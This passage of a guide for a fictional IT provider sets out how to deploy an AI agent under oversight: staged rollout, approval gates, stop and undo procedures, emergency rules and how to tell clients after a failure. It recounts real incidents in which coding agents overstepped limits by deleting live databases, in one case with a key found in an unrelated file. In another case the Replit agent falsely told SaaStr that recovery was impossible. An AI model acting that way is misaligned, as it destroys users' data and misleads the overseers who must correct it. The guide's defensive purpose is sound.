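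People also spend time producing records that nobody will use. Business of Tech encourages providers to sell clients an evidence package with monthly attestations and audit-ready reports, and says insurers and auditors are beginning to ask who has authority over AI decisions. The demand may well be real, but a provider that sells evidence of its own good work has a reason to choose measures that look good, such as "100% of actions approved". A client would learn more from the number of unmatched actions and the results of the test requests, including the failures.

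Requiring technicians to type a reason for every approval is a common waste of time. At 15 seconds each for 20 requests a day, the typing would take about 21 hours a year, and most entries would soon read "OK" or "disk clean-up". The invented provider asks for a reason only when a technician refuses a request or approves one despite a warning. The service manager reads those reasons every month and uses the refusals to correct the rules.

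## Starting small, stopping and undoing

The invented provider has 30 clients whose answers allow the AI agent in some form. Switching it on for all of them on the same morning would test every control at once, on machines people need for work. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), summarising the six cyber agencies' guidance, advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally. The guidance, as quoted in Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, puts "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also suggest looking at simpler solutions for repetitive work. For example, a tested script that runs every Sunday can empty temporary folders without an agent.

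### Five stages, each with a required result

| Stage | Where | What the agent may do | Result required before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | All 30 clients | Read, and propose changes that technicians carry out themselves | 150 serious proposals, at most two of them harmful |
| Routine changes | Five laptops at the bookkeeper's firm, which volunteered | One kind of change at a time, starting with power settings | Five planned changes of each kind; technicians undo them all and find nothing missing |
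| Scripts | The same five laptops | Run scripts that a technician has read | 20 planned scripts that do what their requests predicted; one deleted folder restored from backup |
| One client | The firm's 60 laptops | Everything the firm agreed to | 20 working days with no lost file and no action that bypassed the gate |
| More clients | Five clients, then the rest | Whatever each client agreed to | The same result at the five before the rest follow |

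The proposals-only stage covers many clients so that there are enough proposals to measure how often the agent is wrong. Thirty clients produce about 15 serious proposals a day, or 150 in ten working days. The agent has a 96% chance of passing if 0.5% of these are harmful, as the provider's cost estimate assumed, but about a 6% chance if 4% are. The technicians will miss some harmful proposals when they count, so they ask the client before marking as safe any proposal that would delete something outside a temporary folder.

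The five laptops are for testing whether the approval gate, stop procedure and undo procedure work on real machines. At the usual rate, the five together need only one serious change every 25 working days, so the provider has to plan jobs for them.

Every action covers only one machine. When a technician wants the same change on many machines, the gate releases it to one, then to five, then to the rest of that client's machines, with a working day between steps.

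Only the service manager can move the agent forward a stage, but any technician can move it back. If an action destroys a file that someone needed, the agent goes back to only proposing that kind of action, for every client. If an action bypasses the gate, the agent stops everywhere until someone finds out how it happened. A new AI model has to repeat the planned jobs on the five laptops. The provider wrote these rules before it started using the agent, because after an accident in a busy week someone would find a reason to treat it as an exception.

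Each stage also gets new keys, and the provider cancels the old ones. In *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, Jebara (2026) warns providers that a tool tends to keep its original pilot access when it moves into production.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024

Releasing a change in stages can catch a fault that every test has missed, as the security company CrowdStrike learned from an incident that involved no AI agent. CrowdStrike released an update for its Windows software at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes the update reached 8.5 million devices and crashed Windows, by Microsoft's count as reported in Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (2024).

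CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the update's template, which had 21 fields, and the software on the machines, which supplied only 20 values. Earlier updates accepted anything in the last field, so the fault stayed hidden. The July update was the first to check that field, so the software tried to read a value that didn't exist. The automated validator had passed the update because it expected the software to supply 21 values.

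Withdrawing the update protected machines that hadn't received it yet, but those that had crashed needed repair. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the company's Windows installations to come back online.

Customers could already delay new versions of CrowdStrike's main program by one or two releases, but they could not delay content updates like this one, which CrowdStrike did not release in stages. Requiring a person to approve the update would probably have changed little on its own, because a reviewer would have had no reason to reject a small data file that had passed its checks.

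In July 2024, waiting two hours after release would have been enough to avoid CrowdStrike's faulty update, but waiting one hour would not. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing content updates in stages, with a waiting time between them. Customers can now use the *default_content_update_policy* settings to choose early or general release, wait up to 72 hours, pause a category of updates or stay on a particular version. They can delay the "system critical" category but can't pause it.

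Waiting is risky too, since these updates help to detect new attacks. Somebody also has to install them early to find the faults. Where the software offers the choice, the invented provider installs updates early on its own office computers and delays them for its clients.

### Emergencies when the client can't be reached

People skip stages mostly because they are in a hurry. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reported in November that IT teams were rushing to fix security flaws that AI had uncovered, and that some of the patches had caused system failures. For an urgent patch, the provider shortens its stages but doesn't skip any. It patches the spare laptop, then one machine at each client, and then waits 15 minutes. A fault like CrowdStrike's would probably have shown up on the spare laptop.

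Some emergencies also need a decision that belongs to the client, at an hour when nobody there picks up the phone. The client has to settle the following in advance, in a one-page emergency agreement:

- Two people to call. The technician tries both of them twice within 15 minutes.
- The signs of an emergency, such as files turning unreadable on several machines.
- The permitted actions, which are isolating a machine and locking an account.
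- Any exceptions. The dental practice doesn't want anyone to isolate its X-ray computer while patients are in the building.
- An end. The authority lapses after four hours, and the technician then has to try both contacts again.

If neither contact answers, the duty technician may approve anything on that list. Neither she nor the service manager can add to it. She calls a second technician to confirm, but acts alone if confirmation takes more than five minutes.

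The agent gets no extra permissions in an emergency. Isolating machines isn't on its capability sheet, so the technician does it under her own name, and the agent can only help her look things up. Permanent deletions still need the client's approval, since deleting a client's folder is unlikely to be the only way to resolve an emergency. If a laptop's disk is full and the client's contact is on a plane, the technician clears the temporary files and leaves the client's folder alone.

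The service manager reviews every emergency on the next working day. She checks that the signs were on the list and that someone made the calls, and she lifts any measure that is no longer needed. The client gets the same account and can shorten the list. If there was no emergency, the provider treats the action as outside the client's consent, even if it looked sensible at the time.

### Stopping an agent mid-task

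In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, an article posted on X on 10 October, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella (2026) proposes that companies treat advanced AI models like powerful insiders. He argues that models need not be malicious to pose a risk, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. An authorised person should therefore "always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task", and the controls on what a model can reach and do must be outside the model.

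Nadella doesn't go into how to build the brake. Some products already have one. CrowdStrike advertises that analysts can interrupt its security agents while they are running. For the invented provider the difficulty is that the agent runs on a server while its script runs on a client's laptop, so stopping one leaves the other going. Its technicians follow this procedure:

1. **Block new calls.** The technician chooses one ticket, one client or everybody, and the gate refuses all further calls from the agent for that group.
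2. **Deal with the running script.** She ends it at once if it is deleting or sending files. She may let an installation finish, because half a network driver can leave a laptop offline and out of her reach.
3. **Cancel what is waiting.** The gate drops all pending requests and unused approvals. She then checks the remote management tool's own queue.
4. **Withdraw the keys.** She cancels them in the remote management tool, which issued them. Deleting the gate's copy would do nothing about any other copy.
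5. **Test the result.** A harmless read on that client's machines must now fail, and the same read at another client must still work.

The provider's capability sheet lists as unknown whether a waiting script still runs after the feature is switched off. To find out, the provider can take its spare laptop offline, queue a harmless script, switch the feature off and reconnect the laptop. If the script runs, a technician who relied on the switch could stop the agent on Monday and still have its script run on a machine that reconnects on Thursday. The gate normally prevents this by sending scripts only to machines that are online, but the procedure still includes checking the tool's queue in case a script reached it another way.

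Switching the agent off for one client works only because each client has its own key and its own queue. If clients shared a key, the provider could not stop the agent for one client without also stopping it for the other 29.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The ability to stop an AI tool is of little use against a single action that finishes before anyone can intervene. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane describes such a case at his company, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds.

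The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment at the hosting company Railway. When a credential didn't match, it deleted a storage volume to fix the problem, using a key it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that key to manage web domains, but it worked for everything in the account. The backups were stored in the same volume, so they were deleted too.

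The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and helped his customers rebuild the bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database.

In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that customers who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour window to both. At least one employee knew of the difference beforehand. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum, a staff member told a customer whose volume had been deleted on 13 April that the dashboard's recovery window didn't apply. Crane writes that Railway offered no narrower kind of key, but Abdelwahab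 writes that narrower ones existed and Railway hadn't made the choice obvious.

Nobody at PocketOS had decided that this agent could use that key or touch live data. An approval prompt in the coding tool might not have saved the database, because it would have shown a command containing a volume's identification number. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. An agent's later explanation is weak evidence of its reasons, but a tired person reading the prompt could easily have made the same guess. A gate that held the only key to live systems would have stopped the deletion even if nobody read the number correctly. The invented provider therefore searches the agent's server for stray keys every quarter.

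### Reversing a change or restoring a backup

Reversing a change returns the machine to its state before that change. Restoring a backup, however, returns it to its state when the backup was made, so any work people have done since then is lost unless someone redoes it.

| Action | Remedy | What may still be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changed power setting | Change it back | Nothing |
| Isolated laptop | Reconnect it | Working time |
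| Files in the recycle bin | Restore them | Nothing, until the bin empties |
| Permanently deleted folder | Restore from backup | Files saved since the last backup |
| Overwritten database | Restore from backup | Every correct entry since then, unless someone merges the two versions |
| Restart with unsaved work | None | The unsaved work |
| File sent to the wrong place | None | Its confidentiality |

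An undo period helps only if someone notices the mistake before the period ends. Crane noticed within minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample. The bookkeeper's firm wouldn't have opened "Export_old" for months, so neither Railway's 48 hours nor a recycle bin that empties after 30 days would have saved the year-end files. For anything deleted outside a temporary folder, the provider asks the client's contact how long to keep a copy. The provider stores these copies with its other backups, which the agent's keys can't access.

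Replit's agent wiped SaaStr's live database in July 2025 and then falsely claimed that recovery was impossible. SaaStr says this claim almost kept it from trying. A technician should therefore check for backups herself instead of asking the agent. Before restoring anything, she should stop the agent and copy the damaged data, which may contain newer work than the backup.

SaaStr was right to freeze the code, but eleven warnings in capital letters couldn't enforce the freeze. Nobody had decided whether the agent should have access to live data, because SaaStr hadn't realised that its test and live versions shared one database. An approval gate would probably have helped, since a command that wipes a database during a freeze looks wrong even to a hurried reviewer.

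Separating live and development databases helps protect live data even when no one reviews the agent's actions. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation, better restore functions and a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Replit now runs live and development databases on different infrastructure.

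### What the client hears after a failure

Suppose an employee at one of the invented provider's clients keeps scanned contracts in C:\Temp. The agent proposes emptying the folder, the automated reviewer finds nothing wrong, and a technician approves. The client's contact gets this message within an hour of the discovery:

> At 14:12 today, our AI agent ran a script on LAPTOP-08 that permanently deleted everything in C:\Temp, including 640 scanned contracts. One of our technicians approved the script without noticing them. We have restored 612 contracts from last night's backup. Your staff scanned the other 28 this morning, so we cannot recover them. We have no list of their names, so please keep today's paper originals. We have stopped the agent on all your machines, and it will stay off unless you ask us to switch it back on. We are still checking your other laptops for similar losses and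 will write again by 10:00 tomorrow. You can have the full record of this job at any time.

The provider sends the message before it has finished investigating, because the paper originals might be shredded by the evening. It can say that something is still unknown if it also tells the client when to expect an answer. Crane complained that 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Nadella asks for timely disclosure to those affected and some account of which controls failed, and here that means admitting that a person approved the script.

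In the EU, the loss may also be a personal data breach, which under the GDPR includes the accidental destruction of personal data. Article 33 requires a processor, usually the provider, to notify the client without undue delay. The client then normally has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to tell its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put individuals at risk. Contracts and some insurance policies can set shorter deadlines for the provider.

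The provider should tell other clients about the failure if the same thing could happen to them. Any of the 27 clients that allow changes might have an employee who saves documents in a temporary folder, so the provider writes to all of them and suggests they check for this, without naming the client that lost the contracts.

Clients also have to consent again only if the description they agreed to is no longer true. The provider warned in the original request that a technician can miss a wrong change, so an honest mistake doesn't make the description false, and a notice is enough. If the investigation found that technicians had been approving scripts without opening them, the promise that one of them "reads every script" would have been false for every client. The provider would then stop the agent for all its clients, correct the practice or the description, and ask for consent again.

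The repair can also need the clients' consent. The provider can make the gate block the agent from emptying a temporary folder that contains documents, and tell the clients afterwards, because this change reduces the agent's authority. Letting the AI model read the documents to judge whether they matter would need their consent first, because it would send the model data that no client has agreed to share.
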